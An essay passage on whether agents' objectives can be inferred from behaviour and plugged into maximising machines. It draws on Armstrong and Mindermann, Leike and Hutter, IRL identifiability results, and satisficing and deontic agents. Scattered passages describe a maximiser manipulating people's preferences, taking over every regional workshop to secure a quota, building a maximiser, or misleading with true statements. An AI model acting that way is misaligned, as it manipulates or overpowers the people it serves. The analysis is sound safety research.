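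Tyler was therefore right that Dewey's construction can give a real maximiser, which is all the theorem requires. He was also right that we could discard the original agent, but the machine would still need a component that behaves exactly as the agent did. Comparing the 10 scores can never find an action that this component had not already picked, so the critic has the better case on whether anyone gains by building the machine.

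The objection applies to $U_A$, not to $M$. If $M$ also accepted the definition of checkmate as an objective, its comparisons would determine which move it made, because the definition doesn't specify one.

### Whether a universal language explains anything

Another participant compared utility functions to the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy. Astronomers could match the motions of the planets by adding enough spheres, but Newton's theory makes the same predictions from a much shorter description. The participant thought that predicting a person with a utility function takes more bits than describing them as a human being with interests and tolerances, and that people don't work like economic agents internally.

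Tyler said this was like arguing that a computer can't model a bridge because the model is made of bits and the bridge is made of atoms. Tyler argued that utility functions, like computers, can model anything. The critic replied that this universality makes them a poor model, because a tool that fits everything equally well doesn't favour one prediction over another.

Tyler's reply answers the remark about what is inside people, because a model of a bridge doesn't need to contain steel. But the model is informative because an engineer has given it particular loads and strengths. The same computer could just as easily run a model of a bridge that never falls down, so we can't infer from the universality of computers whether a particular bridge will hold a 40-tonne lorry.

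If all 10<sup>20</sup> plans open to the 20-step agent are equally likely under a theory, the agent's actual plan has a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup>, which is no better than guessing each action at random. To predict better than chance, we have to treat some utility functions as more plausible than others, for example by favouring those with short descriptions.

Once we do that, however, the critic's claim about bits is too strong. The policy-matching function adds only a fixed amount to the length of any program that behaves like the agent, so a utility description never needs to be much longer than the alternatives. For some agents it may be much shorter, such as a perfect chess player that searches every line of play quickly by some complicated method. But Tyler's universality guarantees only that the description won't be much longer, which is a weak reason to explain people this way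 and an even weaker reason to build machines this way.

### Comparing objectives, and removing noise

Policy-matching functions are unsuitable for the comparison of objectives that Tyler hoped for, though such a comparison would be valuable. A beginner and a grandmaster who both want to win at chess will choose different moves in most positions, so their policy-matching functions will differ for almost every game. Someone who compared the functions would conclude that the players want very different things. The comparison only shows where their moves differ, which we could find out by comparing the moves.

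To compare agents' objectives, we need functions that leave out skill, such as functions of the final result. We also need a rule for choosing among the many functions that fit each agent. The common form is more useful when people write the functions for $M$ themselves. A designer could compare "win" with "win, or at least draw" and see that they differ only in the value of a draw. But someone must already have stated those objectives, and the comparison doesn't use the general description.

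Tyler mentioned noise in the brain to argue that a person's utility function may be simpler than the person. His critic asked how much simpler, and supposed that each moral comparison between two worlds took 10<sup>15</sup> operations. A computer performing 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would then need about three billion years to compare 10<sup>20</sup> plans. Tyler had also said that the essentials of the function are in DNA. The critic replied that extracting the function from DNA would require simulating the growth of an embryo and then the brain, and that if DNA counts as containing the function in this sense, one might as well say that the laws of physics contain it.

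The last exchange shows that a description can be short and still take a great deal of work to use, a distinction that Tyler's reply misses. The genome is much shorter than a complete map of a brain, but $M$ would need an answer about each plan, and on the critic's account the genome gives one only after somebody has grown a person, or simulated doing so.

Noise raises a more basic problem for step 1. Some of the noise in a person's brain may never affect what they do. We can leave that noise out of $U_A$, but also out of a program that imitates the person, so $U_A$ gains no advantage. Other noise does affect behaviour, and $U_A$ has to include it because only an exact match scores 1.

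A chess player who blunders once in every 50 moves doesn't maximise the checkmate function, though that function is far simpler than the player, as Tyler would expect. Given the checkmate function, $M$ would not blunder, which may well be what a designer wants. But the proof supplies a different function and doesn't help us find this one. To leave out the blunders, we first have to decide which moves were blunders, which requires knowing what the player was trying to do.

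## Why an agent's behaviour does not reveal one objective to plug in

Designers would most like to plug in human objectives. A machine that worked out what a person was trying to do could pursue that aim more competently than one that copied the person's behaviour, blunders included. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer a reward function from behaviour.

Suppose Ruth eats a biscuit when the tin is on the kitchen table but not when it is in the cupboard. Her behaviour is consistent with two opposite objectives. She may want to eat biscuits but forget about them when she can't see the tin, or she may want to give them up but lose her self-control when she sees it. A helpful machine would get the tin out in the first case and keep it in the cupboard in the second.

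### The objective or the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a planner paired with a reward function. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, so it represents everything about the person except the objective, including skill, biases and memory lapses. A pair fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works, so watching for longer could not help.

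Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$ does this for any reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Ruth faces two situations with two possible actions in each, so there are four possible policies. If a reward function gives 0 or 1 to each combination of situation and action, there are 16 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4<sup>16</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, planners. Whichever reward function we pick, exactly a quarter of the planners turn it into Ruth's policy. So if we started out thinking all planners equally likely, watching Ruth would not change the odds between reward functions.

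Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that fit any policy but that nobody would accept as an account of a person. The table lists them for Ruth, along with the two ordinary explanations.

| Planner | Eat, tin out | Leave, tin out | Eat, tin away | Leave, tin away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: returns Ruth's policy for any reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
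| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Forgets what is out of sight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives in to what is in sight | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The indifferent planner contains the whole policy, and its reward is zero. The greedy planner's reward is again the policy-matching function, scored one step at a time. A competent maximiser would behave differently depending on which row's reward it was given. With the zero reward, it would have no reason to do anything. With the greedy planner's reward, it would copy Ruth, and with the anti-greedy planner's reward, it would do the opposite of everything she does.

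Armstrong and Mindermann also give a bound on how badly a machine could do in this position, which they take from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. The regret of a policy is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best available. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever policy $\pi$ the machine adopts,

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

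Suppose the machine has to choose once between putting Ruth's tin on the table and putting it in the cupboard, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, when the machine picks an option worth −1 and the other was worth 1. A machine that always picks the same place risks the full 2. Tossing a fair coin lowers the worst case to 1, and no other strategy lowers it further. These worst-case figures don't measure how likely such a loss is.

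The ambiguity causes a further problem if the machine can influence the person. People who buy a product after seeing a manipulative advert may have acquired a taste for it, or the advert may have overridden their judgement. In the first account, the planner is rational and the reward function changes when the advert appears. In the second, the reward function stays fixed and the planner fails. Both accounts fit the behaviour, and a machine that gives the first even a small probability may best meet its own objective by manipulating people into wanting something that is easy to provide.

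### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the strange pairs, though they may seem contrived, do very well on simplicity as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Preferring simple explanations therefore does not rule them out, although it does get round many similar impossibility results.

A program for any pair that fits Ruth becomes a program for her policy if we add one short instruction, "run the planner on the reward". A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three strange pairs. For example, the instructions for the indifferent planner are "ignore the reward and return this policy". Proposition 7 is that if these conversions never add more than $c$ bits, each strange pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the simplest pair that fits.

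Proposition 8 concerns the sign of the reward. Write $-p$ for the planner that reverses the sign of its input and then does what $p$ would do. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

so $(-p,-R)$ fits whenever $(p,R)$ does, and its length differs by at most $c$ bits. The Ruth who likes biscuits and forgets hidden ones has a twin who dislikes biscuits, pursues whatever she dislikes, and forgets hidden ones.

Both propositions assume a programming language in which the conversions are short. Someone could design a language that breaks this assumption by encoding the correct pair as a single 0. But the conversions require little more than inserting minus signs and finding the largest number in a list, so they should be short in most languages.

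The propositions do not quite show that a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong answer. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, as in AIXI's weights, a pair ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. A sensible pair could therefore still be the most probable if it were among the very shortest. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need Conjecture 9, that sensible pairs are not close to the shortest. They argue for it but do not prove it, because a definition of "sensible" precise enough for a proof would nearly solve the original problem.

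They argue in part that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that separates this effect from what people really want needs a figure for each product. However, a person's policy already includes what they would pay in every situation, so the question is whether dividing it into preference and bias takes further information.

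Their evidence that the division depends on who makes it is that people divide the same behaviour differently. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. People who considered Allais's choices disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the division depends on who makes it, the policy alone cannot determine it. This evidence is more persuasive than their remaining argument, that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple method.

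Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. We could penalise running time, which would count against the greedy planner because it has to run Ruth's policy once for every action it scores. But the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, and so does a greedy planner that can read the reward's program. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward fails because one member of each strange pair is trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally long excludes all three strange pairs, but it still allows a planner that stores what Ruth does when the tin is out, combined with a reward that stores what she does when it is away.

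### The same policy in the beliefs

Ruth might also have the peculiar belief that departing from her routine even once would ruin the rest of her life. If so, she will stick to it whether or not she likes biscuits.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser, a belief of this kind. AIXI begins with a weighted mixture $\xi$ of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy $\pi$ and add an environment $\nu$ that matches $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure. The new mixture, for some small positive $\varepsilon$, is

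$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

They call this the dogmatic prior. While AIXI follows $\pi$, the two parts make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights, which stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.

Scale the rewards so that every policy's value lies between 0 and 1, and suppose that after some history $h$ the policy $\pi$ still has a value above $\varepsilon$ under $\xi$. Let $\alpha$ be the action that $\pi$ takes next and $\beta$ any other action. Then

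$$V^*_{\xi'}(h\alpha)\ \ge\ V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)\ >\ \varepsilon\ >\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\ \ge\ V^*_{\xi'}(h\beta)$$

The last step holds because a departure earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, departing from $\pi$ is worth at most 0.0099. AIXI will therefore follow a policy that it expects to earn 0.02, even if some other policy has a value of nearly 1 under the original mixture $\xi$.

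AIXI's objective throughout is to maximise total reward. Only its beliefs have changed, and we can choose them to produce nearly any behaviour. If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, then for every policy there is a mixture under which only that policy's actions are optimal along the histories it produces. Under what Leike and Hutter call the indifference prior, nothing AIXI observes during its lifetime depends on its actions, so every policy is optimal, just as with a constant utility function.

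Even under the dogmatic prior, AIXI may abandon $\pi$ once the reward it expects from $\pi$ falls below $\varepsilon$, because it then has little to lose. The prior also depends on an odd choice of programming language. A program for $\nu$ has to include $\pi$, so in most languages it would be long and get a tiny weight. Giving it nearly all the weight amounts to choosing a language in which it is short. Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions, by contrast, need a reasonable language. There is no generally accepted account of which languages are natural, so it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with the odd one.

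### Trading probability against utility

Different combinations of ordinary beliefs and utilities can also explain the same choice. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains tomorrow and winning £10 if it stays dry. She may think rain has a 50% chance and value the money equally in either weather, or she may think the chance is one in three and value money twice as much on a wet day, perhaps because she would need a taxi.

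Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general reason. Let $f(s)$ be what option $f$ pays in state $s$. For any probabilities $p$ and $q$ that give every state some chance,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))=\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right]$$

The left side uses the probabilities $p$ and a utility function that ignores the weather, while the right side uses $q$ and a utility function that depends on the weather. Both give every option the same expected utility, so no choice between options could be evidence for one over the other. The numbers for Ruth are as follows.

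| Bet | Rain 1/2; £1 is always worth 1 | Rain 1/3; £1 is worth 1.5 if wet, 0.75 if dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £10 if wet | 5 | 1/3 × 15 = 5 |
| £10 if dry | 5 | 2/3 × 7.5 = 5 |
| £10 if wet, £4 if dry | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 |

The difference matters once someone plugs Ruth's utility function into a better-informed machine. Suppose the machine has an excellent forecast of a 40% chance of rain. If £1 is always worth 1, it should take the dry-weather bet, which has an expected utility of 6, against 4 for the wet-weather bet. With the weather-dependent utilities, it should take the wet-weather bet, which has an expected utility of 6, against 4.5 for the dry-weather bet. Both accounts of Ruth fit all her bets, but they lead the machine to bet differently on her behalf because the designer keeps her utilities and replaces her probabilities.

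Baccelli points out that an agent's choices don't support the assumption that a pound is worth the same in all weathers, because the standard axioms hold equally well if its value varies. He gives an example with two currencies that trade one for one if some event happens and two to one if it doesn't. The probability we infer for the event then depends on which currency we treat as having a constant value, and that choice is only a convention.

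Many decision theorists have concluded that choices reveal beliefs only when people can influence which state comes about. Baccelli disputes this and argues that some rivals of expected utility theory are less exposed to the problem of inferring beliefs from choices. He does not think this makes the problem any less embarrassing for those who want to infer beliefs that way.

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, which assigns probabilities and utilities to events, allows another kind of trade. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the exact rule. Set the zero of utility so that the certain event has utility 0. Then for any positive $a$, and any $c$ that keeps $1+cU(A)$ positive for every event $A$, these new probabilities and utilities represent the same preferences:

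$$P'(A)=P(A)\,\big(1+cU(A)\big)\qquad\qquad U'(A)=\frac{aU(A)}{1+cU(A)}$$

Demski's *probability is real and value is complex* describes a traveller at a fork. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller initially considers all four combinations of world and path equally likely. Applying Broome's rule with $a=1$ and $c=-\tfrac12$ gives the last two columns.

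| Event | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden city | 25% | 1 | 12.5% | 2 |
| Bandits | 25% | −1 | 37.5% | −0.67 |
| Village | 25% | 0.5 | 18.75% | 0.67 |
| Swamp | 25% | −0.5 | 31.25% | −0.4 |
| Take the left path | 50% | 0.25 | 43.75% | 0.29 |
| Take the right path | 50% | −0.25 | 56.25% | −0.22 |

The traveller takes the left path on both accounts and ranks the six events in the same order. But under the new beliefs, Right World is 71% likely if the traveller takes the left path, although the path has no effect on which world it is. When a reader asked how such a correlation could arise, Demski agreed that it is "definitely weird" but replied that it follows from the theory's axioms. A further objection in the comments was that someone who considers the path and the world independent has already ruled these beliefs out.

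Preferences over gambles with stipulated probabilities would distinguish the two accounts. An even chance of the golden city or the bandits has utility 0 on the original account, which is worse than taking the left path, but utility 0.67 on the new account, which is better. Broome explains that other theories use preferences over such gambles to determine probabilities. Some of these gambles are causally impossible, such as letting a coin toss decide tomorrow's weather, and Jeffrey thought it an advantage that his theory did not need them. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences determine the probabilities only when the utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because $c$ must then be zero.

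### Assuming how people make mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it is possible to infer what people want. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with plenty of data, would be enough to infer what someone wants.

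A common assumption is that people are noisily rational. A Boltzmann-rational person takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$. The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how good the action is compared with the optimal policy, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person acts on such differences. If $\beta$ is 1 and Ruth eats a biscuit 88% of the time when she sees the tin, eating one must be better than leaving it by $\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2. We can infer the size of this difference from her mistakes because we know how she makes them. If she always acted optimally, she would eat a biscuit every time, and we would learn only that eating was better.

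In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what remains unknown even with unlimited data. One ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. If $\Phi$ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, Ruth gains $5\gamma$ on entering the kitchen and loses 5 on leaving it. These cancel after discounting, so she has no new reason to go in or out.

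The other ambiguity is that behaviour reveals only the average reward of an action, not how the reward varies with the result. Suppose Ruth posts a birthday card, and the post loses half of all cards. One reward function gives 2 if the card arrives and 0 if it gets lost, and another gives the reverse. Posting is worth 1 on average under both, so if keeping the card is worth 0.5, she posts it under either function.

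Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the person's behaviour leads to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this holds for a Boltzmann-rational person if the machine acts in the same environment, because all the reward functions that fit then rank every policy in the same order. If the person acts optimally, the reward functions that fit all have the same best policies but, except in the most trivial environments, do not all rank the rest in the same order.

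The guarantee disappears when the machine's actions have different effects from the person's. A machine that could either deliver Ruth's card by hand or throw it away would deliver it under one of the two reward functions and throw it away under the other. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and if the effects of actions differ at all, two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be at distance 1. The same is true if the machine discounts the future at a different rate from the person and its actions affect what happens next. This seems to me a serious problem for the plug-in plan, since much of the point of a better maximiser is that it can do things people can't.

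Restricting the form of the reward helps identify it in some environments. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers a noisily rational expert whose reward may depend only on the state. The expert's behaviour then determines the reward up to an added constant, provided that every non-constant shaping function would produce a difference between actions. The example of Ruth's card does not meet this condition, because none of her actions separates a delivered card from a lost one.

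The assumption about mistakes also has to be nearly right. Skalse and Abate show that if we assume Boltzmann rationality, we will still correctly identify the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If Ruth is trying to give up biscuits but eats one 88% of the time, she doesn't meet this condition, and we would conclude that she wants them. To recover the full ranking of policies, we can be wrong only about how noisy the person's choices are. If we instead assume that people always act optimally, that assumption has to be exactly right. The inference also fails if we use the wrong discount factor, which is worrying because most methods assume that people discount at a constant rate, and there is a lot of evidence that they don't.

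### Watching in more environments

Observing a person in varied environments can resolve some of these ambiguities. If Ruth pays extra for recorded delivery, she presumably wants the card to arrive. Armstrong and Mindermann report that observing an agent that always acts optimally, under every possible set of effects its actions could have, leaves only the zero and the unit of its reward undetermined. Skalse and Abate cite a similar finding that combining observations from different environments narrows down the reward of a noisily rational agent.

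Observing an agent in more environments does not necessarily help us identify its objective if we don't know its planner. Ruth, who pays for recorded delivery, could have a twin with the opposite reward and a planner that pursues whatever the twin dislikes. The twin would also choose recorded delivery, and would match Ruth in any other environment we tried.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from an agent's reward to its world model, which includes what the agent thinks its actions will do. It examines which actions remain possible given all the models that fit the agent's behaviour, rather than trying to find the correct model. This can give guarantees about what the agent will do in some new situations without identifying its objective.

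### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show what we might gain by looking at how an agent decides. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and two tens. Her opponent Bob can win only if he holds the other two tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, and the hand ends.

Alice may call because she wants the money and trusts the cards, which make her the likely winner. Or she may call because she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. Her objectives in the two cases are opposites, but so are her beliefs about who will win, so she calls either way. One program for Alice might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, while another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. Anyone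 who could read the program would know which objective she had.

But the reader has to know what the program's variables stand for. Armstrong and Mindermann's programs have helpful names for the parts that estimate from the cards and from the player. Brains have no such names, so someone has to work out which activity in Alice's brain represents the cards and which represents her hopes about Bob.

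Even in a fully labelled program, the sign of the reward is open to interpretation. If a program calculates a number for each action and takes the action with the lowest number, an engineer will call the number a cost and say that the program is trying to minimise it. On the anti-greedy reading, the number is a reward and the program is minimising its own reward. The engineer's reading is surely better, but it assumes that agents broadly try to get what they want, and that assumption is not in the code.

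## Kinds of agent that do not maximise, and what is lost when their behaviour is plugged in

Many agents are not trying to get as much of something as they can, though anyone who infers an agent's objective from its behaviour usually assumes that it is. People take the first decent flat they see, refuse to tell profitable lies, and brush their teeth without comparing the alternatives. An agent is non-maximising if its behaviour does not come from maximising an objective, even if some utility function over histories fits that behaviour.

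Dewey's construction works for any such agent with a deterministic policy, and a machine given the resulting function would copy the agent. Designers would like to plug in a shorter objective, but one that matches what the agent usually does may still lead a strong maximiser to do things the agent never would.

### Stopping at good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon describes a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything above it as satisfactory. The seller takes the first satisfactory offer. Simon called this kind of choice satisficing, and an agent that chooses this way is a satisficer.

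Simon considers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replies that offers may come one at a time, so the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. It can also be far easier to find a good option than the best one. Simon tested this idea on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allowed about 10<sup>24</sup> continuations, but by looking for a clearly won position, he could decide after examining fewer than 100.

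Some sellers who set an acceptance price are maximisers. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. Waiting for the last day is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. Half of the second day's offers are above it, and they average $17,500, so reaching the second day is worth 0.5 × 17,500 + 0.5 × 15,000 = $16,250, which is the best acceptance price for the first day. Simon derives the general rule, but points out that the seller needs almost complete information about future offers to apply it. A seller without that information might start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in.

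The economist Reinhard Selten distinguished satisficing from maximising that takes the time and effort of thinking into account. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) quotes his warning that bounded rationality should not be "confused with optimization under cognitive constraints". Selten argued that nobody can optimise an unfamiliar problem when time is short, because working out the best way to spend the time is another unfamiliar problem, which also takes time.

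A workshop manager's choice of plan can show whether an outcome utility fits a satisficer. The manager needs 100 items by Friday and accepts the first plan with at least a 90% chance of success. The manager rejects a plan with a 50% chance, then thinks of hiring a second machine, which gives a 95% chance, and stops looking. A more drastic plan, taking over every workshop in the region, would have given a 99.99% chance.

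Let $s$ be the utility of making at least 100 items and $f$ the utility of falling short. If the manager would stay with the 95% plan even on hearing of the drastic one, then

$$0.95\,s+0.05\,f\ \ge\ 0.9999\,s+0.0001\,f$$

which simplifies to $f\ge s$. But the manager passed over the 50% plan in favour of the 95% one, which requires $s\ge f$. So $s=f$, and the utility function is constant. We could add the upheaval of a takeover to the outcomes, and perhaps the manager does dislike upheaval. But a satisficer would also stay with the 95% plan if the alternative were quiet, cheap and 99.99% certain.

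A strong maximiser will choose the takeover even if its objective is as modest as "make at least 100 items", which the manager normally achieves. If its utility is 1 for reaching 100 and 0 for falling short, it prefers the takeover because the probability of success is 0.9999 rather than 0.95. A 101st item adds no utility, but the maximiser can always gain by becoming a little surer of the first 100. Even after making them, it might count them again and then build a better counter.

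The manager's history utility has to include the order in which plans come to mind and the level that counts as good enough. Simon suggests that this level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. If the level doesn't adjust, a satisficer may never settle on a plan, and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds that a simple learning agent keeps exploring if its satisfaction level is too high.

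A satisficer can still be unsafe. The manager would have accepted the takeover if it had come to mind first, since 99.99% is also good enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) adds that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because maximising can be a very effective way to get a satisfactory result.

### Refusing to lie

Clara, a hotel clerk, never lies to guests. A utility function that depends only on outcomes cannot describe her, because she will fill a room by telling the truth but not by lying.

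Moral philosophers have a standard way to deal with this, called "consequentialising". Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best outcome, and to consequentialise a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. James Dreier's recipe is to take whatever features of an action matter in the theory and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids lying, for example, the fact that someone has lied counts as a bad consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method is attractive because it keeps the appealing core of consequentialism without utilitarianism's counterintuitive verdicts. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Portmore argues that the recipe works for any plausible theory.

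Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that it does not work for every theory. He treats a moral theory as a rule that says which options a person may choose from any finite set, where each option is a complete possible world. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds whose top options are always the permitted ones. This is equivalent to three conditions:

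- Agent neutrality: anyone facing the same options has the same permissions.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always permitted.
- Dominance: if $x$ is permitted and $y$ is forbidden when both are available, then $y$ is forbidden whenever $x$ is available.

To prove that the conditions are enough, Brown ranks $y$ at least as high as $x$ if $y$ is permitted when they are the only two options. Since something is always permitted, this ranks every pair. The proof must also rule out inconsistent rankings. Suppose $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$, and $z$ at least as high as $y$, but $z$ ranks below $x$. Then $x$ makes $z$ forbidden when all three are available. If $y$ were permitted there, it would make $z$ forbidden in a choice between $y$ and $z$. But $z$ is permitted in that choice, so $y$ must be forbidden when all three are available. By the same reasoning, $x$ is forbidden too.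 Nothing is then permitted, which contradicts the second condition.

Clara's rule fails agent neutrality. Suppose either Clara or her colleague Dev tells one lie. Under the rule, Clara should choose the world in which Dev lies, and Dev should choose the world in which Clara lies, so no single ranking of worlds fits both choices. One could give each person a separate ranking, but Brown shows that many rankings would then fit equally well, and everyone would no longer be maximising a single good. This isn't a problem for a designer who only wants a function for Clara.

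Satisficing violates dominance, and this is a more serious obstacle for a designer. Brown gives the example of a theory that permits any option with at least 0.8 times the well-being of the best available option.

| Options (total well-being) | Lowest permitted | Is 100 permitted? | Is 80 permitted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | Yes | No |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | Yes | Yes |

The first row requires the world with 100 to rank above the world with 80, and the second requires them to be equal. Brown's proof doesn't conflict with Dewey's, because Brown lets the same world appear in different sets of options, while a history can record which options were on offer. A utility function over histories can therefore score the choice of 80 low after the first set and high after the second. Brown considers making value depend on the alternatives in this way, and again objects that more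 than one ranking would fit. This objection matters to a philosopher who wants to say what the good is, but not to a designer, who can use any ranking that works.

The other difficulty is deciding how bad a lie should be. If a lie subtracts 1,000 points from the utility, a maximiser will lie to gain 1,001. If a lie is infinitely bad, any plan with some chance of leading to one has an expected utility of minus infinity, so a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of a lie ranks no better than a plan that makes a lie certain.

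The wording of the objective also matters. Suppose Clara is about to move to a desk where she expects the manager to pressure her into five lies a year. One lie on a transfer form would let her stay where she is. The objective "tell as few lies as possible" favours lying on the form, but Clara tells the truth because her rule forbids lying now. A strong maximiser given the objective might also stop speaking to guests, or mislead them with true statements.

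*Deontology for Consequentialists* describes a rule-follower as responding to something that came before the act, such as a promise, rather than aiming at a result after it. Clara can therefore keep her rule without predicting anything. A utility function over histories that described her behaviour would have to score each statement by what she knew when she made it, and also cover everything else she does at the desk.

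### Preferring neither

Omar has to choose between two treatments. The long treatment gives him 20 years at 70% of full health, and the gentle one gives him 15 years at 90%. He can't rank them. When a doctor offers an improved long treatment, with 20 years at 71%, he prefers it to the original but still can't rank it against the gentle one. This suggests he doesn't find the original two exactly equally good, because if he did, any small improvement to one should settle the choice.

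No single utility function represents these preferences. If the long and gentle treatments had equal utility, Omar would have to prefer the improved one to both, and if they had unequal utilities, he would already prefer one of them. His preferences are incomplete, so they violate the first von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms.

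A set of utility functions can do the job that one function can't. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, show that if an agent's preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, there is a set $\mathcal U$ of utility functions such that

$$L\succeq M\iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x)\ \ge\ \sum_x M(x)\,u(x)\quad\text{for every }u\in\mathcal U$$

The theorem requires the set of prizes to be a compact metric space, a condition that always holds when there are finitely many prizes. Dubra and colleagues also show that the set of utility functions is unique in a well-defined sense, although more than one set can represent the same preferences. For example, adding the average of two functions already in the set changes nothing, because whenever both functions rank one option at least as high as another, their average does too.

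Omar's set could contain just two functions, one for years and one for health. We can think of them as a committee of two sub-agents, each with a veto.

| Treatment | Years | Health | Score if a year is worth 5 points of health | Score if a year is worth 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 20 | 70 | 170 | 110 |
| Long, improved | 20 | 71 | 171 | 111 |
| Gentle | 15 | 90 | 165 | 120 |

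The committee approves the change from long to improved long, because health goes up and years stay the same. It rejects any change between gentle and either long treatment, because one member always loses. Simon used the same structure when he replaced a single pay-off with a list of them, which could belong to the members of a group or to one person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige. The committee is still an as-if description, so there need not be two parties arguing inside Omar.

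Suppose that when Omar can't rank his options, he keeps the treatment he is on unless the committee approves a change. If he starts on gentle, he refuses improved long. If he starts on long, he refuses gentle but accepts improved long. No outcome utility can fit these choices, because it would have to put gentle at least as high as improved long, long at least as high as gentle, and improved long above long. A history utility can fit them if it includes the treatment he started with.

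The last two columns of the table give scores that a designer might plug in instead. Both match Omar's one firm preference, for improved long over long, but they also settle the question he left open, in opposite directions. A maximiser with the first score would take him off the gentle treatment, even if the switch needed an operation that lowered his health by four points, because 166 is still more than 165. Omar himself would have stayed on the gentle treatment. The next section covers whether a trader could exploit his reluctance to switch.

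### Running on habits

People like sweet food because, when calories were scarce, their ancestors who liked it tended to leave more children. But people don't choose sweet food for its effect on reproduction. Someone who picks a diet cola gets the sweetness without the calories, and usually doesn't mind. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides therefore describe organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness.

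In the ancestral environment, "get enough calories" or "have many descendants" would have predicted this behaviour fairly well, but both objectives predict it less well in a supermarket. If a strong maximiser of descendants took charge of a man's life, it would have him skip the cola and donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. The man's own history utility has to contain his habits and what triggers each one, including what he does in front of a fridge full of drinks that his ancestors never saw.

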